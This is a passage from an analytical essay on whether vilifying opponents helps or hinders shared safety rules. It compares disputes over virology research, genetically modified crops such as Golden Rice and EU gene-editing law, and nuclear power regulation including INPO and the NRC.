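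It is harder to say how much the vilification contributed. Anyone who believed that a laboratory had caused the pandemic would probably have wanted a ban even without any hostility toward virologists. The change of president also mattered, since the same experts then faced a very different policy. There is better evidence that abuse kept some virologists from speaking in public, as Goodrum reports. Their silence would have left officials with less advice about where a ban might go wrong.

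The attacks have continued since. *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026) reports that in June prosecutors charged Vincent Munster, an NIH virologist, with bringing biological specimens into the country without proper documents. Weeks later Paul ordered Fauci to appear before a Senate committee. The new policy depends on scientists to report their own mistakes within 24 hours. Those who see the charge against Munster as part of a campaign will be slower to do so, even if the charge is sound.

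The 2026 policy therefore looks more like a rule one side imposed than one both sides share. Some scientists, particularly those around Biosafety Now, may well embrace it, but most virologists will comply because they need the money. That is a weaker commitment than Meselson and Wald gave to the Cambridge report. If the next president replaces the policy, few of the people who spent a decade asking for stricter rules are likely to defend it.

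Outside hostility has also given the old rivals something in common. After the 2024 election, Evans thought it might be time for the Cambridge group and Scientists for Science to "bury the hatchet" and oppose Paul's bill together. They would still have had to agree on a better rule, starting with what it should cover.

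## Genetically modified crops: can camps that each see a moral wrong agree on rules?

In June 1992, an English professor named Paul Lewis called genetically modified food "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times*. American regulators had recently decided to treat most such food like any other. If companies wanted to sell it, Lewis joked, perhaps villagers should light torches and head for the castle. Protesters and British newspapers took up the word. Like Mayor Vellucci's monster in Cambridge, it is an insult aimed more at what was made in the laboratory than at the people who made it.

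Opponents were harsher about Monsanto, the American company that dominated the early market for modified seed. Some called it "Monsatan". In 2013 protesters in dozens of countries joined a March Against Monsanto, and in 2016 campaigners held a mock trial of the company in The Hague. Some of the criticism was not enemy framing. Monsanto sued farmers who saved its patented seed for replanting, and people could object to those lawsuits without believing its managers were evil.

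The supporters' most famous attack was Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* (2016), in which more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its campaign against Golden Rice. Scientists engineered this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to the letter, lack of the vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months. The laureates accused Greenpeace of supporting "the criminal destruction of approved field trials" and asked how many poor people must die before this counted as a "crime against humanity".

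Richard Roberts, who organised the letter, hoped it would win a concession. He told reporters that other groups might follow if Greenpeace changed course, according to World Grain. Greenpeace did not change course. In its reply the next day (Greenpeace, 2016), a campaigner in Manila denied that anyone was blocking the rice, which she said had "failed as a solution". She also answered an accusation about motives with one of her own, saying that corporations were "overhyping" the rice to win approval for more profitable crops.

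Other critics questioned the laureates' expertise. ENSSER's *Who is to blame for the failure of GM golden rice?* (2016) reports the view of the scientists Angelika Hilbeck and Hans Herren that hardly any of the signatories had a solid record in agriculture or the causes of hunger. This is ordinary criticism that readers can check. But Roberts repeated his charge in 2023, when Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* quoted him as seeing "a very strong argument" that stopping the rice was a crime against humanity.

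### How many opponents are beyond persuasion

Scott et al. (2016) found reasons to doubt that data could settle the matter, although the laureates assumed it should. In 2013 they surveyed Americans who resembled the population in age, gender and income. They kept the 859 who passed two attention checks, then excluded 56 who gave contradictory answers. Of the remaining 803 people, 64 percent (515) opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Among those opponents, 71 percent (366) agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These absolutists made up 46 percent of the 803.

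The absolutists were also the most disgusted by stories of people consuming modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, averaging 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reported that 93.1 percent of opponents in France and 87.4 percent in Germany gave the absolutist answer.

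People who say they would oppose genetically modified food whatever its risks and benefits may not mean it literally. The question asks them to imagine a modified food with great benefits and hardly any risk, but someone who thinks such food is dangerous may answer as if the danger were still there. Edward Royzman and colleagues tested this in the five studies of *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* and concluded that most apparent absolutists either did not understand the question or could not validly answer it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell "to near zero". Most opponents were willing to welcome modified food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful.

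"Near zero" may be too low, because people who refuse to imagine safe modified food might be refusing on principle, and the screening could remove them. Still, Scott's own survey gives the critics some support. Asked about fishing that kills dolphins, 72 percent of respondents gave the absolutist answer, and it is hard to believe that so many would keep to it in a famine.

Researchers also disagree about which emotion is involved. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, connect absolutist answers with a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things, which they treat as a kind of fear. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, calculate that perceived harm predicts people's moral judgements 30 times better than disgust does, but Scott's team disputes this figure. If fear of harm is the main cause, evidence of safety is more likely to change minds.

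In a minor result that bears directly on rules, people felt more disgust in three of the four food stories when the eater did not know the food was modified. Scott et al. had not predicted this and suspect that people thought the seller had deceived the eater. If so, some opponents might care more about being able to refuse the food than about another safety study.

### Why approvals stopped in Europe and not in the United States

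American regulators look mainly at the finished product. Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the Agriculture Department checks whether a modified plant could act as a pest, and the Environmental Protection Agency treats a crop that kills insects as a pesticide. Developers consult the Food and Drug Administration about food safety, but consultation is voluntary for most of these crops. Seed companies and most large farmers have accepted this system. Many campaigners never accepted it and spent two decades demanding labels.

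The European Union reviews a crop because of the method that produced it. Under a 1990 law, a company applied to one government for approval, and the others could object and force a vote. Approvals stopped after October 1998, though no law ordered the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up new approvals until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing modified products, and the other governments did not outvote them.

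The mad cow crisis did not by itself put British shoppers off modified food, although it is the usual explanation for Europe's resistance. In February 1996 two British supermarkets began selling purée made from modified tomatoes, in clearly labelled tins that cost less by weight than the ordinary kind. The next month British ministers admitted, after years of reassurance, that infected beef had probably killed people, and the first American modified soya arrived that autumn. Shoppers had bought about 1.8 million tins of the purée by late 1997, when the beef crisis was still in the news. Sales collapsed only after a scientist claimed on television in August 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and newspapers began campaigning against "Frankenstein food". The beef scandal may have made people more willing to believe those warnings.

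The tomatoes also suggest that shoppers will accept modified food if it benefits them. The soya and maize that followed helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers no benefit they could notice, so even a slight worry was enough reason to choose another product.

Trade interests explain some of the pattern. European livestock farmers depended on imported soya, and modified soya had won approval in 1996, before the halt. The halt mostly hurt American exports of maize, a crop Europe grows for itself. But it also hurt European chemical companies developing modified seed, so protectionism can't fully explain the pattern.

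The word "Frankenfood" came from the United States, where the crops spread anyway. A general love of nature doesn't explain the difference between the United States and Europe either, since Neuroscience News' *Confronting ‘Yucky’ Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods* describes a preference for natural things on both sides of the Atlantic before modified food appeared. Public alarm probably did matter in Europe, because shoppers could act on it by reading labels and ministers by withholding their votes. But that alarm was about food, and it is much harder to find a decision that depended on calling anyone wicked.

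The nearest thing to an agreement between the camps is Monsanto's promise in October 1999 not to sell seeds engineered to produce sterile plants, which critics had nicknamed "Terminator". Campaigners had attacked the company over this technology for more than a year. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, had also asked Monsanto to give it up, even though he supported crop biotechnology and his foundation funded work on Golden Rice. This looks like a radical flank effect, in which pressure from radicals helps moderates win concessions. Monsanto also gave up very little, since sterile seeds were years from the market.

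### The rules that ended the halt

Directive 2001/18, which took effect in October 2002, requires a company to assess the environmental risks of each crop, release it in stages and monitor it after sale. Officials must consult the public, and an approval lasts at most ten years. A government with new evidence of danger can suspend an approved crop on its own territory. Two further laws in 2003 required sellers to track modified ingredients through the supply chain and label foods that contain them, unless the modified material was accidental and made up no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. The European Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a sweet maize for import.

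Governments still disagreed about the crops. Neither side could repeatedly muster the large majority it needed in votes, so the decision fell to the Commission. Scott et al. note that eight European countries used the safety clause to ban particular crops. In 2015 the EU stopped trying to impose a common policy on growing the crops and let each country refuse one without arguing that it was dangerous. Seventeen countries did so for their whole territory. By then Monsanto had withdrawn its applications to grow new crops in Europe. A few countries, mainly Spain and Portugal, continued to grow one insect-resistant maize.

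Imports continued, and European farmers still feed their animals modified soya. Campaigners have long resented that shops do not have to label meat from these animals, and companies dislike the delays. Still, most companies, governments and campaigners worked within this system for about twenty years, so it comes fairly close to a shared safety rule. Some activists rejected it and tore up trial plots that officials had approved.

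American food companies accepted a label much later, and only under the threat of differing state laws. Vermont passed a law requiring labels from July 2016, and companies that had fought them for years then wanted a single federal standard, as universities had when towns began to regulate recombinant DNA. Congress passed one that month. It lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and many campaigners called it a sham. Complying with different state laws would have cost the companies money regardless of how politely Vermont had treated them.

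### A trade case and a treaty

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's halt on approving modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval in advance. By then Europe had resumed approvals, though some national bans continued. Canada and Argentina later settled their cases by agreeing to regular talks with European officials, but winning the case did little to make Europeans grow or eat the crops.

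Negotiation had already achieved more by January 2000, when countries adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on exports of genetically modified crops. The talks had collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The main grain exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, feared that importers would use safety as an excuse to shut out their crops. The European Union and most developing countries wanted to be able to refuse a crop before the science was certain. Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister, chaired the later rounds. He gave five blocs of countries equal places at the table and had their spokespeople draw coloured balls to decide who spoke first.

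The compromise treats seeds and food differently. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and wait for its government's consent. The government has 270 days to decide and must rely on a risk assessment, but it may refuse even if the evidence of harm is incomplete. Grain for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade, does not need this consent. Instead, governments post their approvals in an online register, and shippers declare that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. An importing country can still restrict grain under its own laws.

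More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. Their exporters still have to meet importers' rules, so the treaty affects them even though their governments haven't joined. Negotiators reached agreement despite public hostility. European anger was near its height, and protesters had disrupted a trade summit in Seattle only weeks earlier. The hostility may have made exporters more willing to settle, but they also had a commercial reason to do so, because without a treaty each importing country might have set its own procedure.

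The negotiators, however, were officials, and few of them had called one another criminals. They only had to agree on who could say no, when, and on what evidence, not on whether genetic modification was wrong.

### What happened to Golden Rice

Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer invented Golden Rice in 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop bashing GMOs, say 107 scientists and economists*. They used genes from daffodils and a bacterium, but the first version contained little beta-carotene. In 2005, scientists at the company Syngenta replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and raised the amount up to 23-fold. Farmers in poor countries who earned less than $10,000 a year could grow the rice without paying royalties. This exemption makes Golden Rice a poor example of corporate greed, although companies could reasonably hope that a charitable crop would improve the reputation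 of their other crops.

The critics had some good points. Greenpeace's statement cites two researchers, Stone and Glover, who pointed out that nobody knew whether badly undernourished children could turn the beta-carotene into vitamin A, or how well the beta-carotene would survive months of storage. In 2012 Greenpeace had also drawn attention to a study in which researchers fed the rice to Chinese schoolchildren. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly told the parents that the rice was genetically modified, and the journal retracted the study in 2015.

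On 8 August 2013, about 400 protesters broke into a trial field in the Bicol region of the Philippines and uprooted the genetically modified rice growing there. Philippine officials had approved the trial, so the protesters were plainly refusing to accept a rule. The destruction probably caused little of the crop's delay, because the rice was also being tested at several other sites and its leading version had a separate problem. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that this version yielded less than ordinary rice, and breeders had to switch to another. In 2016 GMWatch, a website that campaigns against modified crops, publicised an article in which a scientist from the institute said that Greenpeace had not obstructed its work.

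The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. Opponents, including Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG (a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations), then asked the courts for a writ of kalikasan, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a modified aubergine until officials could prove that they had followed the law and that the crops were safe. The judges did not find that the rice had hurt anyone, but reasoned that caution should prevail while scientists disagreed.

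Greenpeace's 2016 denial that anyone was blocking the rice was at least defensible, because the crop was not ready, but by 2024 Greenpeace had helped to block it.

Officials contested the ruling, and work on the rice has continued. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) reports that the government's rice institute announced a successful pilot harvest of Golden Rice that summer. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, calls it high-zinc rice in the headline, so the report is uncertain evidence of what farmers grew. A pilot is also far from ordinary sale. In November, ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) described a study of whether Filipino consumers would accept the rice, in which communication and market access were among the factors that mattered. Twenty-seven years after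 its invention, Golden Rice is not the widely eaten food its inventors intended.

The dispute has already moved to another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, which the Philippines approved in June 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG objected to weak safeguards and to the threat to crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods. Officials could negotiate about all of these, for instance by offering longer monitoring or protecting traditional varieties. Accusing Greenpeace of mass killing, by contrast, makes it harder for the group to back down without seeming to admit guilt.

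### Europe's new law: softened or outvoted?

Newer gene-editing methods have forced Europe to revisit its rules. They can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point (targeted mutagenesis) or add genes from plants it could breed with (cisgenesis). In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants came under the 2001 directive. The EU adopted a separate law for these plants on 17 June 2026, after more than eight years of negotiation according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

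The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, breeders can sell the plant much like any other, but they must label the seed bags, and officials list the variety in a public database. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. Breeders need a risk assessment and authorisation for these, sellers must label the food, and countries can refuse to allow their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

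Supporters made concessions. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or to make insecticides could never enter category 1. These two traits account for most of the crops Europeans have fought over since the 1990s. Crops that carry genes from unrelated species also remain under the older rules. The campaign group GMWatch acknowledges in *Review 606* that the industry has been unable to roll back the restrictions on existing modified crops.

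But the campaigners had not softened their opposition, and they lost the vote. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), Mute Schimpf of Friends of the Earth calls the result "a dark day for European citizens" and accuses politicians of putting the profits of a few companies first. The member of Parliament who led the bill through called it a "historic victory". Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes two of the largest farm organisations calling it a "landmark decision". Austria voted against the law. GMWatch attributes the industry's recent success partly to Brexit and the rise of the far right, which would mean that the people in power changed while the opponents kept their position.

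So far only one camp has accepted the law, and opponents are now trying to overturn it. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government and a group of German organic breeders have filed separate cases, and that more than 300 organisations, experts and public figures had called on Slovakia to act. In Magyar Természetvédők Szövetsége's *Új GMO-k* (2026), environmental and organic groups urge Hungary to sue too. The European Commission will not apply the new rules until 17 July 2028, so judges may have time to rule before anyone can sell a plant under them.

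Opponents mainly complain that people will lose the power to refuse these plants. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which wants Austria to support Slovakia's case, argues that the law severely restricts freedom of choice. Seed bags will state that a plant belongs to category 1, but food made from it, such as bread, will carry no such label. Supporters can reply that no test may be able to tell such a plant from a conventional one, so a food label would be expensive to enforce and would warn people about a difference that might not exist. That is a fair argument about risk, but it does not answer people who want to avoid the method itself, whom the old labels satisfied best. Supporters could have kept a food label while dropping the risk assessment, which would have tested whether opponents wanted a choice or a ban.

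## Nuclear power: did a common threat make rivals police one another?

In the autumn of 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that American radiation limits would permit 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded their laboratory and had set the limits. The law required it both to promote and to regulate nuclear power.

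Gofman and Tamplin assumed that everyone in the country received the highest dose the rules allowed for the general population. They also assumed that small doses do proportionally as much harm as large doses, whose effects scientists knew better. The AEC's experts doubted this, and added that the whole country could never receive the dose allowed at the fence of a power station. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the radioactive liquid and less than 1 percent of the radioactive gas they were allowed to release. AEC commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would together cause less than one extra case of cancer a year.

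Gofman and Tamplin had estimated what the rules permitted, while Thompson had estimated what the plants would actually do. The AEC could easily have met much of the criticism by lowering the limits to about what plants already released. Its own regulatory staff was proposing this, which was a larger cut than the tenfold reduction Gofman and Tamplin first asked for.

### How the radiation dispute turned personal

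In a longer history for the NRC, Samuel Walker describes the argument as sharp but civil at first. It worsened after a Livermore manager pressed Tamplin to revise a paper that called for a halt to building new plants. The AEC's commissioners had decided against restricting the two men, but the manager either did not know this or ignored it.

In March 1970 Gofman said of AEC officials that "there is not a shred of honesty in any one of them", and predicted that they would soon relax the radiation limits. About a week earlier, the officials had privately tried to tighten the limits, but the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had stopped them. Gofman was framing the officials as enemies, and he was wrong about what they were doing. He also called the limits "legalized murder", which condemns a policy but comes close to calling its authors murderers.

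That July the *Washington Post* reported that the laboratory had transferred eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker judges that they were retaliation. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, had warned that firing the two men would backfire and had urged the agency to answer them in public debate. The transfers backfired by making the charge of a cover-up more believable. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* points readers to a conflicting account of the quarrel by John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division.

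In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that in effect cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold. Some utility executives complained that it had "capitulated to the demands of Gofman and Tamplin". They were partly right, since the AEC would probably not have defied the congressional committee without pressure from critics. But AEC staff had begun work on lower limits before the dispute, most plants could already meet the targets, and the new Environmental Protection Agency was threatening to act first. Tamplin called the proposal a step in the right direction. Gofman dismissed it because the old limits formally remained in place.

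The critics also won a review of radiation risks by the National Academy of Sciences. Calabrese argues in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that the dispute changed how regulators in the United States and beyond estimate cancer risk. He regrets this because he rejects the assumption that harm is proportional to dose.

The insults probably did not help. According to a *Science* article that was respectful of Gofman and Tamplin's position, their "verbal overkill" alienated other scientists. They had respected credentials, a frightening number and a sympathetic senator, and the AEC made them look like martyrs. Gofman later told Mother Earth News that they had not set out to campaign against nuclear power.

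The dispute over heated water from nuclear plants shows how pressure could change utilities' behavior through cost alone. The discharge could harm fish, and in 1969 *Sports Illustrated* accused the AEC of letting plants overheat whole waterways. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment, because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity had come to cost more than the towers.

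### What the cooling hearings exposed

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, emergency pumps must flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested this emergency cooling on a model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. Nobody had predicted this, which meant that the methods for predicting an accident were unreliable. The result did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

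The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from Congress. After the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971, the AEC issued interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, replied that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. Its report contained no new evidence, but some scientists at the AEC's own Oak Ridge laboratory privately had similar doubts about the rules.

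Opponents were already raising the issue at hearings on individual plants. A court opinion on Justia describes a case in which they made 31 objections about safety and radiation. The licensing board rejected 17 and set 10 aside because they challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) general regulations or its cooling rules. In November 1971 the AEC announced a single national hearing on emergency cooling.

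The hearing took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the UCS's work on the hearing, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The UCS was the coalition's technical arm. AEC employees made up the hearing board, so the agency was judging its own rules.

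Despite this, the critics could question the AEC's experts in public, and some of those experts admitted doubts. The final rule made small but important changes, such as lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, after the UCS had complained that 2,300 was too high. The testimony was often bitter, but the cross-examination was the useful part of the confrontation because it made officials defend particular numbers, which accusing them of dishonesty would not have done.

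Hostility also made some evidence easier to overlook. Walker argues that the focus on failed tests obscured the successful ones and the AEC's cautious assumptions. Some listeners stopped weighing the evidence. After hearing a radiation expert from a government laboratory debate a critic, one student said, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

### Why Congress broke up the AEC

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into a research agency and the NRC, which would only regulate. Critics had long complained that the AEC's two jobs were "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". Congress could remove this conflict of interest without deciding whether anyone at the AEC was dishonest. The AEC's secrecy about the cooling tests made the complaint more convincing.

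But supporters of nuclear power also had a reason to want the change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably to speed up licensing. The two camps could back the same reform while hoping for opposite results. Hostile criticism helped put the break-up on the agenda, and the energy crisis made it more urgent.

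### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lesson. Utilities now learned that one company's mistake could threaten them all. A poll after the accident found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favoured it. Every utility needed the government's permission to operate, so another accident could close plants whose owners had done nothing wrong.

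The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from this predicament. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, before President Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident published its report. The report, quoted in a 2011 review of nuclear safety by the consultancy StoneTurn, already calls the institute "recently created". Claims Journal (2010) is therefore not quite right that the utilities acted on the commission's recommendation.

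Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a system that relies on several kinds of pressure. Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. The team grades the plant and discusses its faults with the company's senior managers. Once a year the chief executives meet privately and learn how the plants rank. An executive who can ignore a regulator may find it harder to face colleagues whose businesses depend on how that plant is run. A poor grade also raises what a utility pays for insurance through a company the utilities own together.

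Nuclear power suited this arrangement unusually well. Only 26 utilities ran reactors on 66 American sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, and their plants were fairly similar. The utilities rarely competed for customers in those years, so they could share their mistakes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission proposed a similar institute for offshore drilling, but oil companies were more numerous and worried about revealing proprietary techniques.

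### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

The hardest test came at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO concluded in December 1985 that the company's performance was still declining. Little changed, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after confirming that operators had been sleeping on duty. A letter seeking public hearings for the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania added that staff had fought with rubber bands and paper balls.

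INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the Philadelphia Electric Company that Peach Bottom "was an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company answered that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", though its senior managers accepted full responsibility. The company's president resigned on 3 February 1988, and Three Mile Island Alert (2019) connects the resignation with INPO's criticism.

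Pate's criticism was as harsh as much of what campaigners said, but it was about conduct that the company could correct. He also plainly wanted nuclear power to succeed, so the managers could not dismiss his criticism as an attack on the industry.

Peer pressure alone did not work on the company. INPO had warned it privately for years, but the warnings failed until the NRC closed the plant. Rees calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", meaning that utilities listened to INPO partly because they feared something worse from the regulator.

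The public had almost no part in this. Pennsylvania wanted hearings at which it and citizens' groups could question staff under oath and demand the company's internal documents. The NRC referred one request about licence changes to a licensing board but refused wider hearings into the causes of the trouble. In 1992 a federal appeals court also let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a group that Ralph Nader had founded. Secrecy probably made utilities more candid with one another, but it also left campaigners unable to check whether INPO was strict.

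### Whether INPO made the plants safer

American reactors averaged about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. StoneTurn puts the later rate at 0.36 per reactor per year. The plants' output also rose, from 56 percent of capacity in 1980 to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000.

Most of the fall in emergency shutdowns came in INPO's first decade, which fits Rees's account. But in the same years the NRC also demanded better training for operators, put at least two resident inspectors at each site and began collecting industry-wide data on malfunctions. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use for comparison.

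The largest rise in output came in the 1990s, when electricity markets were opening to competition and stronger companies began buying badly run plants. Owners then had a new financial reason to keep reactors running. Some poor performers closed, which raised the average without improving any plant. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, divides the credit among the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a new risk-based approach to regulation.

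Plants can also have serious problems when their figures are good. At the plants that the Union of Concerned Scientists monitored from late 1996 to January 1998, the companies' internal auditors found none of the more than 200 reported problems, which came to light through workers, federal inspectors and equipment failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had just given the plant its top rating, and INPO's visits had not prevented the damage.

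The threat of regulation led the industry to police itself through INPO, which may also have spared utilities from stricter public rules by making them seem less necessary. After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered inspecting how well companies managed their plants. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a post on the scholarly blog Understanding Society, recounts that the industry resisted such inspections and that the NRC deferred to INPO instead in the mid-1980s.

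Even so, INPO probably improved safety. It spread lessons that had stayed inside one company, and it could demand more than the legal minimum. How much of the improvement it caused is uncertain.

### After Chernobyl

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl made the problem international, because an accident in the Soviet Union frightened voters in countries with quite different reactors. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share lessons and inspect one another's plants. Soviet managers joined even though they had faced nothing like the American protest movement. This suggests that an accident with shared consequences can be enough to bring operators together, regardless of how critics portray them.

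WANO was weaker than INPO. Its inspections were at first voluntary, and no single regulator backed it. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when a tsunami caused three reactors there to melt down in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant rather than on its design, including the height of its sea wall. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent inspections and added plant design to what inspectors examine. Blandford and May argue that the industry should also study minor incidents and near-accidents, because these often foreshadow larger ones.

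### Why Germany closed its plants

In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the plant was never built. Larger and sometimes violent confrontations followed at other sites. Some protesters called the industry an "atomic mafia", while others objected to the technology itself. The movement helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998.

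In 2000 the German government and the utilities agreed to limit how much electricity each reactor could still produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. In return, the government promised to let the plants run undisturbed until they reached the limit. Bitter opponents had negotiated a rule that was costly for the utilities, which suggests that hostility doesn't always prevent agreement. But the government had the votes to close the plants anyway, and many campaigners thought the deal was far too slow.

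The deal lasted until 2010, when Angela Merkel's government, which was more sympathetic to nuclear power, extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Merkel reversed course after the Fukushima accident a few months later, and parliament voted by a large majority to close every plant by the end of 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

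The Fukushima accident determined when Germany decided to close its reactors, but it does not explain why France kept its own. Decades of protest had given Germany a strong anti-nuclear party and a phase-out plan that politicians could revive. France also depended far more on nuclear electricity, so closing its plants would have cost much more. The German movement probably made the closure possible, but it is much less clear that this required calling opponents a mafia.

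### Safer plants, fewer plants and agreement

Safety practices improved mainly because of accidents and the fear of closure. Protest added to that fear, since a public that had doubts about the industry was more likely to shut it down. But operators could start inspecting one another without respecting their critics or even talking to them.

Fewer plants is a different result, although campaigners could fairly count it as a gain in safety. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Hearings and lawsuits added delay, but it is hard to say how much. For more than thirty years after the accident, nobody in the United States started and finished a new reactor. Protest had a larger effect in Germany, but closing reactors does not require the two camps to agree on how to run them.

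Agreement between the camps was rarer. INPO's rules have lasted more than 45 years and utilities follow them, but only one camp adopted them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of twelve chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. When the oil spill commission suggested copying INPO in 2011, Greenpeace said an industry-run body "fails to meet the scale of the problem".

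Federal regulation comes closer to a shared safety rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has spent decades using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hearings and petitions and publishing assessments of the agency's work. StoneTurn quotes the UCS's conclusion that the first ten years of the NRC's current inspection system "had more good than bad", although the UCS found it unacceptable that one reactor could run for two-thirds of the decade with known problems. The UCS behaved as an adversary in Ignatieff's sense. Other groups used the same hearings to try to stop plants altogether, so not all critics of nuclear power accepted the system.

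### American regulation in 2026

That limited acceptance is now under strain. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. He also told the agency to reconsider the assumption that even small doses of radiation do proportional harm, and the rule that companies must keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Both were central to Gofman and Tamplin's dispute with the AEC. The next month Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner. Supporters of the changes say that excessive caution has made reactors slow and expensive to build. The UCS objects that the changes threaten the agency's independence, which was the purpose of breaking up the AEC.

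INPO still works closely with the government. It helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), in which the country accounts to other governments for the safety of its reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives the utilities most of the credit.

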